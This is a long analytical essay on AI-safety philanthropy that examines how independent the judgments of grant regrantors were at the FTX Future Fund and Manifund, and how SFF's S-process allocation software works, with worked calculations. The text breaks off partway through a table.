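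The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, although a few people identified themselves. Forum users thought a public list would overwhelm regrantors with requests and help applicants tailor proposals to one person's known tastes. One user knew a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of the flattery. But without the names, outsiders couldn't check how many regrantors shared an employer or a circle of friends.

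Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. Staff usually screened each grant within 72 hours, checking mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted new projects.

The fund also paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later gave its own money to projects the regrantor had started.

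### Who chose the grants

By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million.

| Size of grant | Number | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million |

The small grants included more than 20 for university students to spend a summer on research or study. The largest grant the fund described was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

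More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, so roughly 50 people made the 168 grants. At most 11 of them chose the large grants that made up three quarters of the money.

A donor can think of the whole portfolio as an average of the regrantors' judgments, weighted by how much each person spent. If w₁, w₂ and so on are their shares of the spending, and their errors are independent, then

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

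The effective number would be 100 if 100 people spent equal amounts. For the actual programme, it is only about 15 if each large grant came from a different regrantor, the six large grants the fund didn't describe were equal in size, and 39 other people split the remaining $8 million evenly. These assumptions make the group look about as large as it could have been.

Shared errors further reduce the number of independent judges. At an error correlation of 0.3, those 15 are equivalent to 2.9 independent judges, while 100 equal spenders would be equivalent to 3.3. At a correlation of 0.1, the figures are 6.3 and 9.2. Concentrated spending therefore matters most when regrantors think independently. If they mostly share their errors, a donor loses little when half of them make no grants.

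The mid-June count came about ten weeks after the expansion, so some of the inactive regrantors may just have been slow. Others may have examined many proposals and found nothing good enough, but under the single-approval rule their refusals didn't affect what anyone else funded. Some very active regrantors had spent their whole budgets, and staff who liked their grants gave them more money. This is a sensible way to reward good work, but it also moves money towards people whose judgment the staff already share.

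### New projects and familiar judgments

Future Fund staff reported that most of the regrants were opportunities they wouldn't have known about by default. But they also reported that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor.

The first finding is based on the number of grants and the second on dollars. The programme's 110 smallest grants made up 65% of all grants but only about 6% of the money. The first finding would therefore hold even if staff had known about every larger project and none of the small ones.

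The second finding is equally imprecise. The other 20% comes to about $6 million, which could be two large grants or more than 130 smaller ones, so staff might have agreed with nearly every decision or with only a minority of them.

If both findings do hold across grants of all sizes, one explanation is that regrantors noticed different opportunities than staff did but judged them the same way. For example, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, so they evidently needed little persuading once they knew about him.

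Staff had also tried public forms on which anyone could suggest a grant or a prize, but these proved less useful than they had hoped. Perhaps the regrantors were better informed than the public, in which case the fund might not have needed to give them budgets just to find grants. Or perhaps people search harder when they have money to spend. The summer update doesn't compare regrantors with the grant recommenders, who had no budgets. That comparison could have helped to separate these explanations, especially as staff had partly randomised who got which role.

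Regrantors sometimes found projects through sources they already knew. One had reviewed Manifold Markets' application to the Long-Term Future Fund before arranging a $1 million investment in the company, which runs prediction markets with play money. Manifold also received a grant through the Future Fund's open call, and the charity it set up to receive that grant became Manifund.

Another possibility is that regrantors chose projects they expected staff to like. Suppose a regrantor is choosing between an odd project that she thinks has a 60% chance of succeeding and a more conventional one with a 40% chance. If staff are much more likely to follow up on the conventional one, she has a financial reason to choose it. She could also expect fewer questions from the screeners and a better chance of a second budget.

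There is a little direct evidence that regrantors chose grants they expected staff to approve. One person whom a regrantor had approached thought the regrantor was mostly looking for grants the staff would accept. A grant recommender later reported that staff had approved 11 of their 21 suggestions, accounting for 32% of the money they had requested. Someone with that record would soon learn what staff would approve. These are two people's recollections, though, and regrantors with budgets probably got grants approved more easily. Staff said they had rejected few regrants as harmful or inappropriate, which could be because regrantors judged well or because they carefully anticipated what staff would reject.

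Staff and regrantors may instead have agreed because the projects were good. The 80% figure can't establish this, because it would have been just as high if both groups had overrated the same kinds of project. Staff offered the figure as one measure of whether the programme was avoiding waste, so they were treating agreement with themselves as a sign of quality.

Staff could have learned more by scoring proposals before they saw who recommended them, then following the results for years. The grants they would have declined matter most, because if those did as well as the rest, the regrantors' judgment was adding something staff would have missed. The fund planned a systematic review after October, but it did not last long enough to follow grants for years.

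### Strangers who applied

The fund also tried to reach beyond its contacts with an open call for applications, which it advertised heavily on Twitter. It received over 1,700 applications in three weeks and funded 69 of them. Staff had hoped to attract people who sympathised with their aims but worked in other fields, such as technology founders, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas of interest.

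Biosecurity was a partial exception, with grants to researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of Ottawa. In AI alignment, the most notable find was Lionel Levine, a professor at Cornell whose group received $1.5 million. The table compares the open call with the fund's other routes. Its shares are approximate, and "effective altruism" in it means projects that support the movement itself.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Share of money for AI or effective altruism |
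|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 58% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 30% |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | 40% |

Regrantors put a larger share of their money into the community's two core subjects than staff did. This weakens the claim that regrantors corrected the staff's blind spots, but doesn't disprove it. Two AI projects can rest on different ideas, and a few large grants could change any of these percentages.

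The open call's result might mean that outsiders had little to offer, or it might mean that the test was badly designed. One forum user doubted that three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to the community to develop a fundable idea. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and had connections to effective altruism, but still heard of the fund only in mid-April, after applications had closed.

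Another difficulty is that the staff decided which applications were "interesting". They could reject most applications quickly because these had little to do with the fund's goals, and many others seemed to have been forced to fit them. An outsider with a good idea might well write a proposal that looks like this. The open call brought in a wider range of proposals but didn't change who judged them, so shared errors of judgment could still screen out unfamiliar projects.

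As a check, one forum user proposed scoring borderline applications, which would have let researchers later compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it. Staff would have rated the two groups nearly equally, so a difference in what they achieved would mostly show the effect of the money. Finding out whether staff were also misjudging unfamiliar proposals would have required approving some of the low-scoring ones at random, which the same user also suggested.

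Staff had no immediate plans for another open call, partly because regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar. People outside the regrantors' circles therefore had no obvious way to seek funding, since they couldn't look up a regrantor to write to.

### One donor

By September 2022, the Future Fund had awarded $160 million (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). FTX collapsed that November, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. The fund's leaders resigned within days and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

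All the regrantors' budgets had come from Sam Bankman-Fried, so they would have lost them at the same time even if no two regrantors had ever agreed about a project. In Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, an independent researcher who had received $33,000 through the programme describes an acquaintance who had quit a job and moved to another country, assuming the money would continue.

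The damage also reached projects that had never taken money from FTX. Open Philanthropy said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that its own funds had no exposure to FTX, but that if FTX's giving stopped, it would have more applicants and would have to fund a smaller share of them. Adding donors whose wealth came from somewhere else would have protected projects from this, but adding a hundred more regrantors would not have.

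### A shared misjudgment

Depending on one donor is risky even when everyone judges that donor correctly, but people in the community had also misjudged Bankman-Fried in the same way. In *A simple point about existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. This made him sceptical of their ability to predict threats to humanity, which are more distant and more complex.

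One forum user replied that the fund had held a public competition for project ideas. Anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's businesses, and apparently nobody did. Professional investors missed the fraud as well, and a person can well be good at choosing research students but bad at detecting accounting fraud. Cowen's example is weak evidence about the regrantors' grants, because it is one error on a question nobody had asked them to answer, but it does show that a hundred people with separate budgets can all leave the same assumption unexamined.

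TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* traces the warnings to a 2018 dispute at Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had started with effective altruists' money and staff. Four executives asked him to resign, accusing him in a planning document of negligence and of misleading investors. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

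According to TIME's sources, Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others warned William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who later advised the Future Fund, Nick Beckstead, who later ran the fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The warnings came both before and after the executives confronted Bankman-Fried. The sources said the concerns met with doubt, or with the view that such quarrels are normal in startups. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions during an investigation, and Karnofsky didn't respond. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reports, citing one person, that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered allegations against him that year and took no action.

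Four months before the collapse, someone also warned a private chat group of the movement's leaders about a possible criminal investigation of Bankman-Fried, according to a *New Yorker* report recounted in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*. One member recalled "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill said he didn't remember seeing the message.

None of the people who gave early warnings predicted a fraud of this kind. Halperin (2023), a lawyer who investigated the affair for the charity Effective Ventures, points out that three of Bankman-Fried's associates testified at the trial that only they and he had known about it. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, an employee who left Alameda in 2018 calls Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive but remembers being treated fairly, and notes that FTX later had audited accounts and passed checks by major investors.

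It would be unfair to blame the community's leaders for failing to predict Bankman-Fried's crime. But a few of them had heard some evidence in private about whether to let so much depend on someone with his record, and most regrantors probably lacked that evidence. The regrantors could see that MacAskill spoke well of Bankman-Fried and that Beckstead worked for him. If a hundred people all rely on the same two or three acquaintances of a donor, they provide only two or three independent judgments of that donor, or fewer if the acquaintances also rely on each other.

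Trust within the community made independent checks seem less necessary. A commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered Alameda in his name alone, and that his co-founders hadn't minded because "everyone trusted each other as EAs". The researcher with the $33,000 thought it odd when the fund told her that she owed no tax on her grant, but she put it down to the usual messiness of effective altruist organisations.

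People in the movement also had a financial reason not to look closely. A pseudonymous critic unaffiliated with the movement entered its essay contest in August 2022 and argued in *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* that members had an incentive to protect their donor's reputation, perhaps by censoring themselves without realising it. An incentive like this can push a hundred people's errors in the same direction.

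It was also nobody's job to investigate FTX. One commenter on the call for an independent investigation doubted that any group in the movement would have taken responsibility for spending $60,000 or more on this. In the commenter's view, Open Philanthropy didn't see it as its role, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was taking FTX's money. The former Alameda employee would prefer that organisations check every donor by default, so that checks don't depend on someone noticing a warning sign and persuading others to take it seriously.

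At least one organisation did run its own checks. The Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Kahn reports that Our World in Data's trustees turned the money down after due diligence, but not what they found.

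## Manifund's regrantors, 2023 to 2026

The year after FTX collapsed, Manifund started a smaller programme modelled on the Future Fund's, with about $2 million to give away over six months. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, their grants and often their reasons, so anyone can count how often regrantors back the same projects.

### Who gave the money away

Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. Manifund's regrantors may fund their own projects, although Manifund promises to examine such grants more closely. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spent $250,000 of his budget on a publication the centre was launching. Richardson thought this was a poor use of regranting, because a donor who admires the centre's work can give to it directly.

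According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by 6 July 2026. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million. The table gives each regrantor's total for that cycle and the share that went to projects no other regrantor backed. It leaves out two people who gave about $100 each.

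| Regrantor | Main job | Total given | Share to projects nobody else backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $450,000 | 25% |
| Joel Becker | METR, later Anthropic | $351,000 | 74% |
| Ryan Kidd | Chief executive of MATS | $214,000 | 47% |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | $168,000 | 39% |
| Richard Ngo | Independent researcher | $120,000 | 17% |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | $110,000 | 0% |
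| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | $100,000 | 40% |
| Lauren Mangla | AI Futures Project | $100,000 | 0% |
| Alexandra Bates | Constellation | $100,000 | 0% |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Investor, later at Mechanize | $95,000 | 29% |
| Austin Chen | Manifund | $92,000 | 44% |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research | $83,000 | 43% |

Nanda and Becker gave 40% of the money. By the formula used for the Future Fund, these 12 people were equivalent to about eight giving equal amounts, even before allowing for shared errors.

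Manifund had looked for people at competing organisations, and the regrantors have many different employers. But most of those employers work on AI safety, and some regrantors have worked at the same organisations. Mangla worked at Constellation, where Bates works, before joining Larsen at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario. Three other regrantors each gave that group $5,000 in May 2025.

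### How often they backed the same projects

Of the 88 projects funded in the 2025 cycle, 25 were backed by two or more regrantors. Those 25 received $1.28 million, or 64% of the money.

| Project | Regrantors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | 5 | $365,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | 4 | $135,000 |
| Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers | 4 | $115,000 |
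| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | 2 | $100,000 |
| AI Digest, which makes explainers and demonstrations | 4 | $97,000 |
| Research on acausal interactions | 3 | $80,000 |
| A blogging fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk* | 2 | $70,000 |
| Five projects that received $28,000 to $50,000 each | 2 to 4 | $177,000 |
| Thirteen smaller projects | 2 to 4 | $139,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,278,000** |

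This total makes the overlap look larger than it was. It includes the film's full $100,000, although Leech gave $97,000 of that. If we treat each project's largest backer as the person who chose it, those people gave about $800,000 of the $1.28 million. The other $480,000, a quarter of all the money in the cycle, came from regrantors adding to a project to which someone else had given at least as much. Forethought and Lightcone received more than half of that $480,000.

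Chen's grants are also a special case because he helps run Manifund and sometimes adds a little money when he approves a project for the site. Excluding his grants, 16 projects have several backers, and those projects received $1.02 million of the $1.89 million granted.

Counting a single cycle misses some overlap between regrantors. Leech was the only regrantor to fund PIBBSS, a research organisation now called PrincInt, in the 2025 cycle, but Kidd had given it $25,000 the year before.

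### Innocent reasons for overlap

Measuring overlap in dollars exaggerates how often regrantors agree, because large projects often need more money than one regrantor can spare. Someone who needs $900 to present a paper at a conference needs only one backer. When Hubinger funded an independent alignment researcher, he wrote that he would have paid the full amount but was running out of money, and asked other funders to top up the grant. In the 2025 cycle, projects with several backers received an average of $51,000, while those with one received $11,000.

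Good projects should also attract several competent judges. Perez wrote that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own safety research and had opened up areas he hadn't considered. If he is right about its value, other researchers would notice it too. But he also got some of his ideas about what matters from the group he was judging. If those ideas are mistaken, other regrantors who learned from Forethought will probably overrate it as well.

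Regrantors would have backed some of the same projects in the 2025 cycle even if each had picked at random from one pool of proposals, backing as many projects as they actually did.

| Proposals in the pool | Projects expected to have several backers |
|---|---|
| 200 | 27 |
| 500 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 7 |

The actual number was 25, so whether the regrantors agreed more often than chance depends on how many proposals they were choosing from. Nobody has published that figure. A separate $1 million round that Manifund hosted in 2026 gives a rough idea of the scale. It drew 581 applications, and the reviewers endorsed 91. If regrantors also take only a small fraction of proposals seriously, they might often choose the same ones without any further similarity in their judgment, but they would still have had to agree on which proposals to take seriously.

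A single pool is also unrealistic. Nanda meets researchers by mentoring them, and Becker hears about others from colleagues. If their pools barely overlapped, chance would produce fewer shared choices, and 25 would be more surprising. A proper comparison would need a list of the proposals each regrantor considered, including those they turned down.

Even a clear excess over chance would only show that regrantors agree. Testing whether they share knowledge or errors would require comparing the outcomes of projects with several backers to those of projects with one, adjusting for size. If the projects with several backers did no better, the additional approvals probably added little information.

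### Opinions from people they trust

The published reasons show how some of the agreement arose. Hubinger's endorsement led Kidd and Weinberg, who was building Manifund's website, to contribute to the first Timaeus grant. Kidd, who gave $20,000, ran MATS, the programme where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so he may have had his own knowledge of Hoogland. The record doesn't show what Kidd or Weinberg would have decided if they had seen the proposal before Hubinger's comment.

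Timaeus had already applied to SFF, and Manifund thinks the public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped it get SFF funding. If SFF's recommenders did give weight to both comments, they may have counted Hubinger's opinion twice, because Kidd had relied on it. An information cascade could begin this way, although a careful reader could see from the published reasons that Kidd's support wasn't independent. Hubinger later became an adviser to Timaeus, so any comments he made about it after that came from someone with a stake in its success.

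Other regrantors have been open about relying on people they know. Larsen gave $40,000 for research on acausal interactions, which concerns how AI systems should act towards agents they can reason about but never contact. He said he had asked "several people who I trust a lot" and that all of them were positive. Few people study this subject, so asking them was sensible. But the people who know it well probably also think it matters, and he is unlikely to have asked anyone who considers the whole subject a mistake.

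In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would "rather defer to experts". He meant the PIBBSS staff, who would choose which research to support. Kidd therefore left the decision to people who knew more, but his grant was not a second assessment of the research.

This kind of reliance also affects grants that look independent. The largest project with one backer in the 2025 cycle was Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, which received $150,000 from Becker. He described his view of the team as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", and named one of them. The grant table lists only Becker, although at least one other person's judgment shaped the decision. If those colleagues also advise other regrantors, their errors could spread to grants for different projects, and counting shared projects would not detect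 this.

Manifund encourages regrantors to ask friends and colleagues for leads, and the studies of venture investors and NIH reviewers suggest that such inside knowledge can be useful. A regrantor can keep most of the benefit by asking a colleague for facts about a candidate but judging the project independently.

### Projects with a single backer

Regrantors also funded projects that a committee of AI safety specialists might not have considered. Abramovitch gave $20,000 to a YouTube channel about progress studies, which examines how societies become richer and more capable, and $8,000 for videos about free speech in Britain. Leech paid for a history of ideas about the future and for a group that studies how science works. Larsen put $40,000 into "standalone world-models", a speculative line of alignment research. Kidd gave $10,000 to a campaign promoting an AI treaty between the United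 States and China.

The film belongs with these, since Leech supplied nearly all the money. Its director, Petr, had worked with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose programme Leech used to produce. Leech wrote that Petr's team made "some of the only AI art I admire", and he could confirm firsthand that they worked far more cheaply than a traditional production. A regrantor whose career had been in research labs probably couldn't have judged that.

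Of the 88 projects, 63 had a single backer, but they received only 36% of the money. More than a third of that share came from Becker, and much of the rest was small grants for travel, equipment or a few months of research. The single-approval rule let regrantors act on their own interests, but it is unknown whether those interests led to good grants.

The organisers are ambivalent about regrantors acting alone. They advertise solo decisions, but when Richardson reviewed three grants that suited the programme less well, Chen noted that such grants were typically large and went from a single, very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had plenty of money. One of the three was a $200,000 grant to Epoch AI from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. Richardson would have been happier with it if several regrantors had shared the cost.

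These positions are compatible if second opinions matter more for large grants than for small ones. However, regrantors who joined only because they trusted Aschenbrenner would not have given a second opinion.

Regrantors who back the same project may also be disagreeing with bigger funders. Four regrantors backed Lightcone, and two of them, Larsen and Mangla, did so partly because they thought it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. If they were right, the grants filled a gap left by other funders, and may have made funding as a whole more varied even though the four regrantors agreed with each other.

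### What the $160 million grant can prove

Manifund's most ambitious claim is that the first Timaeus grant alone justified everything its regrantors have spent. Manifund is treating the donors as if they had bought shares in a startup.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 and later merged into Resolution. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, but Manifund cautiously credits Timaeus with only 20% of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. That share is $32 million, or 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the programme's total budget of $5.2 million.

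The result depends heavily on the share credited to Timaeus. At 50% the return would be 133-fold, while below about 14% the grant would no longer cover the programme's budget. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same proportion of itself each year, but doesn't account for how the later sales would dilute the early backers' stake. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself every year, the three rounds after 2023 would have cut the first donors' stake roughly in half. Their return would then be 27-fold, and their stake would be worth $3.9 million.

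A larger problem is that an organization can raise money without doing good. A startup's investors can eventually sell their shares or receive profits from its customers. Timaeus has no such profits, so the "return" is another funder's decision to spend money. The supposed return would be just as high if Coefficient overrated Resolution.

Suppose Coefficient would back 60% of the young research groups that deserve support and 15% of those that don't. A grant from it would then quadruple the odds that a group deserves support. But suppose the undeserving groups that had won over regrantors did so because the whole field overrates their line of research. Coefficient might then back 45% of those groups, and its grant would multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

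Nobody knows how far Coefficient's errors overlap with the regrantors'. Its staff read much of the same research and belong to many of the same networks. But they had evidence that nobody had in 2023, including three years of Timaeus's papers, and Coefficient had given the group $3.5 million in 2025 before making the much larger grant, so its decision was more than copying. The UK institute had also funded Timaeus, which is some evidence from outside private philanthropy, although people move between that institute and the same research community. Joseph Bloom, for example, received an early Manifund grant and now leads a team at the institute.

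The research itself is better evidence than the money. Richardson thinks later papers have shown that developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) covers a second, less successful request on Manifund, in which Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. It didn't attempt one of the projects, and for another it didn't build the detector it had planned for hidden behaviour in AI models. But researchers elsewhere independently built a similar detector using a closely related method, and it worked. Work that grew out of a third project led to a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers come mostly from outside AI safety. These results are modest compared with a 53-fold return, but they depend less on whether funders share a view.

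Even if Timaeus is a success, the regrantors deserve credit only for what their grant changed. Richardson's and Hoogland's accounts suggest that it mainly let Timaeus start a few months earlier. If so, Manifund's donors can take credit for those months, which may have been very valuable, but not for a share of everything Resolution will do.

Manifund also selected this example after the results were known. It argues that giving depends on rare hits, so a few successes can prove the programme's worth. They can if they are large enough and the regrantors caused them. But later funding is weaker evidence of success than results are, and the other successes Manifund lists include both. Manifund mentions that Rob Long's Eleos AI has raised more than $2 million, mostly from funders in the same field. The evidence for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, is stronger because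 it comes from readers and events unconnected to the people who chose the grant. Two regrantors were its first outside funders, when it ran on $35,000 a year. Its audience has since grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, and it was covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media.

Proposals on Manifund are public, so someone could also track the ones that regrantors ignored. If outside researchers rated the funded and ignored proposals several years later, without knowing which were which, their ratings would be better evidence of the regrantors' judgment than follow-on grants.

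### The search for other networks

In 2026 Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like to have as regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 each if it could raise $2 million. Some had not yet been asked or had not replied. Of the 34, at least 19 had been Manifund regrantors before or had led projects that received its early grants, and six worked at Anthropic.

Manifund sorted the names into categories. Only one person was listed under "interesting networks", the category for people who could bring in different fields, countries, organisations or age groups, and the organisers admitted that their list "could use more of this". That person was Noah Birnbaum, a college student on leave to work at Constellation. He may well know promising students whom older regrantors would miss, but he works in the same shared office as many people already in the field.

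The rest of the list is more varied than the single name suggests. Ivan Bercovich is a venture capitalist, Nathan Calvin works on state legislation and Michael Trazzi organises protests against the AI race. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, knows people in Chinese technology policy whom most safety researchers have never met. Manifund also said that being contrarian or controversial shouldn't rule anyone out. Its emphasis was different in 2023, when it recommended one new regrantor partly for his "extensive set of EA connections".

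Jesse Hoogland was also on the list. Hubinger mentored him, funded him and then advised his organisation, and Hoogland may now choose grantees of his own. Manifund wants its network to grow this way because successful founders often recognise talent and know other promising people. Grantmakers who come up this way can also inherit their mentors' blind spots.

Manifund wants to give more money to people who have "made good calls", which is sensible if it judges those calls by what the projects achieved. But if it judges them by who funded the projects next, regrantors will gain influence by predicting what Coefficient likes, much as the Future Fund's regrantors had reasons to predict what its staff would approve.

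Some people also judge applications for several funders. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were the first reviewers for the separate $1 million round that drew 581 applications, and Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, another pool of money on Manifund's site. If they turn down an applicant for one funder, they may make the same judgment for another.

Manifund has other plans for reaching people its regrantors don't know. It is inviting donors with at least $50,000 to become regrantors, especially those whose networks it doesn't yet cover. It may also pay scouts for referrals, or build a database of everyone in AI safety and use language models to decide who should apply. The database would help a researcher who has no friends among the regrantors, but it wouldn't find someone who has never thought of their work as AI safety. It also wouldn't change who judges the proposals, which was the limitation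 of the Future Fund's open call too.

Manifund had apparently not announced a final group of regrantors for 2026 by late November. The profiles on its website included newcomers such as Roy Rinberg, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, but didn't mark anyone as part of that year's group. Regranting had continued, and since the end of June Kidd had given money to an AI safety group in Nepal and to the British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

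## The S-process at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

Manifund's regrantors decide alone and learn what the others think mainly from their published comments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funded Timaeus soon after Hubinger did, has its judges study the same applications, argue about them with each other for months, and state how valuable each extra dollar given to each applicant would be. Software then divides the money. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", and Lightcone Commons uses a version of it.

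### How the software divides the money

In SFF's 2021 round, each recommender drew a curve for an applicant by setting three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the total at which another dollar would have no value, and how quickly the value fell in between. The software then cycled through the recommenders, each time sending $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender valued most, given what the others had already contributed. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the same turn-taking in a later round.

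Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar. Funders can change these curves until the end, so recommenders don't know how much money they will direct. In 2021 the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each direct $20,000 to applicants, in steps of $10,000. The table shows how much each of them values giving an applicant a first $10,000, a second $10,000 and so on.

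| Recommender | Research lab | Training course | Protest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | Harmful |
| Ben | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | Harmful |
| Chloe | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6, 4 |

Suppose first that Ben and Chloe share all of Ana's valuations. Ana gives her first $10,000 to the lab, which she values at 10. Ben also funds the lab, now valued at 8, and Chloe funds the course, valued at 7. In the second round, Ana funds the lab (6), Ben the course (5) and Chloe the lab (4). The lab ends up with $40,000 and the course with $20,000. Ana would have divided $60,000 of her own the same way, so including Ben and Chloe has not changed the allocation.

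If the recommenders instead use their own valuations, Ana spends both her turns on the lab, Ben both of his on the course, and Chloe both of hers on the protest group. Each applicant gets $20,000, although two of the three recommenders think the protest group does harm.

A fund that averaged the valuations would choose differently. If Ana and Ben each put the harm at −5, the average value of the protest group's first $10,000 would be 0, so the group would get nothing and the lab and the course would get $30,000 each.

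The S-process favours enthusiasm over consensus because the software compares an applicant only with the same recommender's other options, so mild approval from everyone may not be enough. If all three recommenders valued a newsletter's first $10,000 at 4, the averaging fund would pay for it, but the S-process would give it nothing because each recommender has something they like better.

This resembles the single-approval rule that regrantors use, and it has the same weakness, the unilateralist's curse. But Chloe has to defend her choice to Ana and Ben before the money goes out, and a funder who finds their objections convincing can reduce the amount she directs.

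### Choosing the recommenders

All this helps only if the recommenders differ. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, approached people he thought would be good at the job and chose among them partly at random, aiming for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning recommenders. In a reply to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), SFF said that usually three to six of its six to twelve recommenders are returning. Before the 2026 round it also asked the public to suggest recommenders, and it announced themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

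Choosing at random prevents Tallinn from picking only his favourites, but it doesn't make the group more varied than the list he draws from. If the average error correlation between people on the list is 0.3, a random selection will also average 0.3, apart from chance variation. Rotation has the same limit when the newcomers come from the same circle as the people they replace.

Recommenders also declare their conflicts of interest, and in 2021 the group voted on each one. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. This rule has less effect than it would in a committee that votes, because any other recommender can fund the applicant alone. It also doesn't prevent one funder from relying on another's judgment. For example, Weinberg helped fund Hoogland because Hubinger had, and such a rule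 would probably have barred only Hubinger.

### The 2021 round

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was one of the recommenders in 2021. He has many friends in effective altruism but doesn't belong to the movement and has deep disagreements with it. He later published a long account of how the group gave away $9.6 million.

By Mowshowitz's count, most of the money went to organisations whose applications had explicit effective altruist branding. SFF has no formal connection to the movement, and the person who ran it didn't consider himself a member. Mowshowitz thought the other recommenders still reasoned largely within the movement's framework, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists. One of them shared many of his concerns, and the two changed some decisions, but he felt they had mostly failed to get their main points across.

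An organisation's branding doesn't show whether it deserved the money, and Mowshowitz praised the care his colleagues took. His account does show that the S-process gives minority views some protection, since he could fund his own choices without persuading anyone. But if most recommenders think alike, most of the money will follow their shared view.

The recommenders mostly moved in the same circles and, even with several meetings that lasted for hours, had to decide quickly which applicants were competent, so they relied heavily on general impressions. Mowshowitz thought a single vague sentence of concern could badly hurt an applicant. Earlier grants also helped organisations win new ones. Two recommenders could therefore draw their curves separately and still rely on the same reputation.

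There is also evidence that the recommenders disagreed. Mowshowitz believed that any one of them, given the whole $9.6 million, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good applicants. By combining their lists, they spent nearly all of it. Recommenders with identical lists would have returned as much together as any one of them would have alone, so the lists must have differed, at least near the bottom. This also means that the last grants went to applicants that perhaps only one recommender thought were worth funding. An applicant that year could be funded without a passionate supporter, as long as one recommender preferred funding it to keeping the money.

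The form the recommenders filled in could push all their errors in the same direction. By default, an applicant's curve was a straight line from the value of its first dollar, v, down to zero at the largest useful amount, M. If money runs out when the next dollar is worth c, the applicant receives

grant = M × (1 − c/v)

Suppose v is 10 and c is 5. An applicant that can use $200,000 gets $100,000, and one that can use $1 million gets $500,000. Applicants could therefore get more by describing bigger plans, and Mowshowitz thought recommenders didn't correct for this nearly enough. People who rely on the same default will overfund the same ambitious applicants even if they never discuss the applicants with each other.

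### A simulated averager in 2025

In 2025 SFF ran its usual process alongside something close to the averaging fund in the example. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants from twelve recommenders, six in a main track and three each in tracks named Freedom and Fairness. It also lists grants from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated judge that used the average of everyone's valuations. Tallinn provided all the money. The table shows six of the 88 grants.

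| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated averager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
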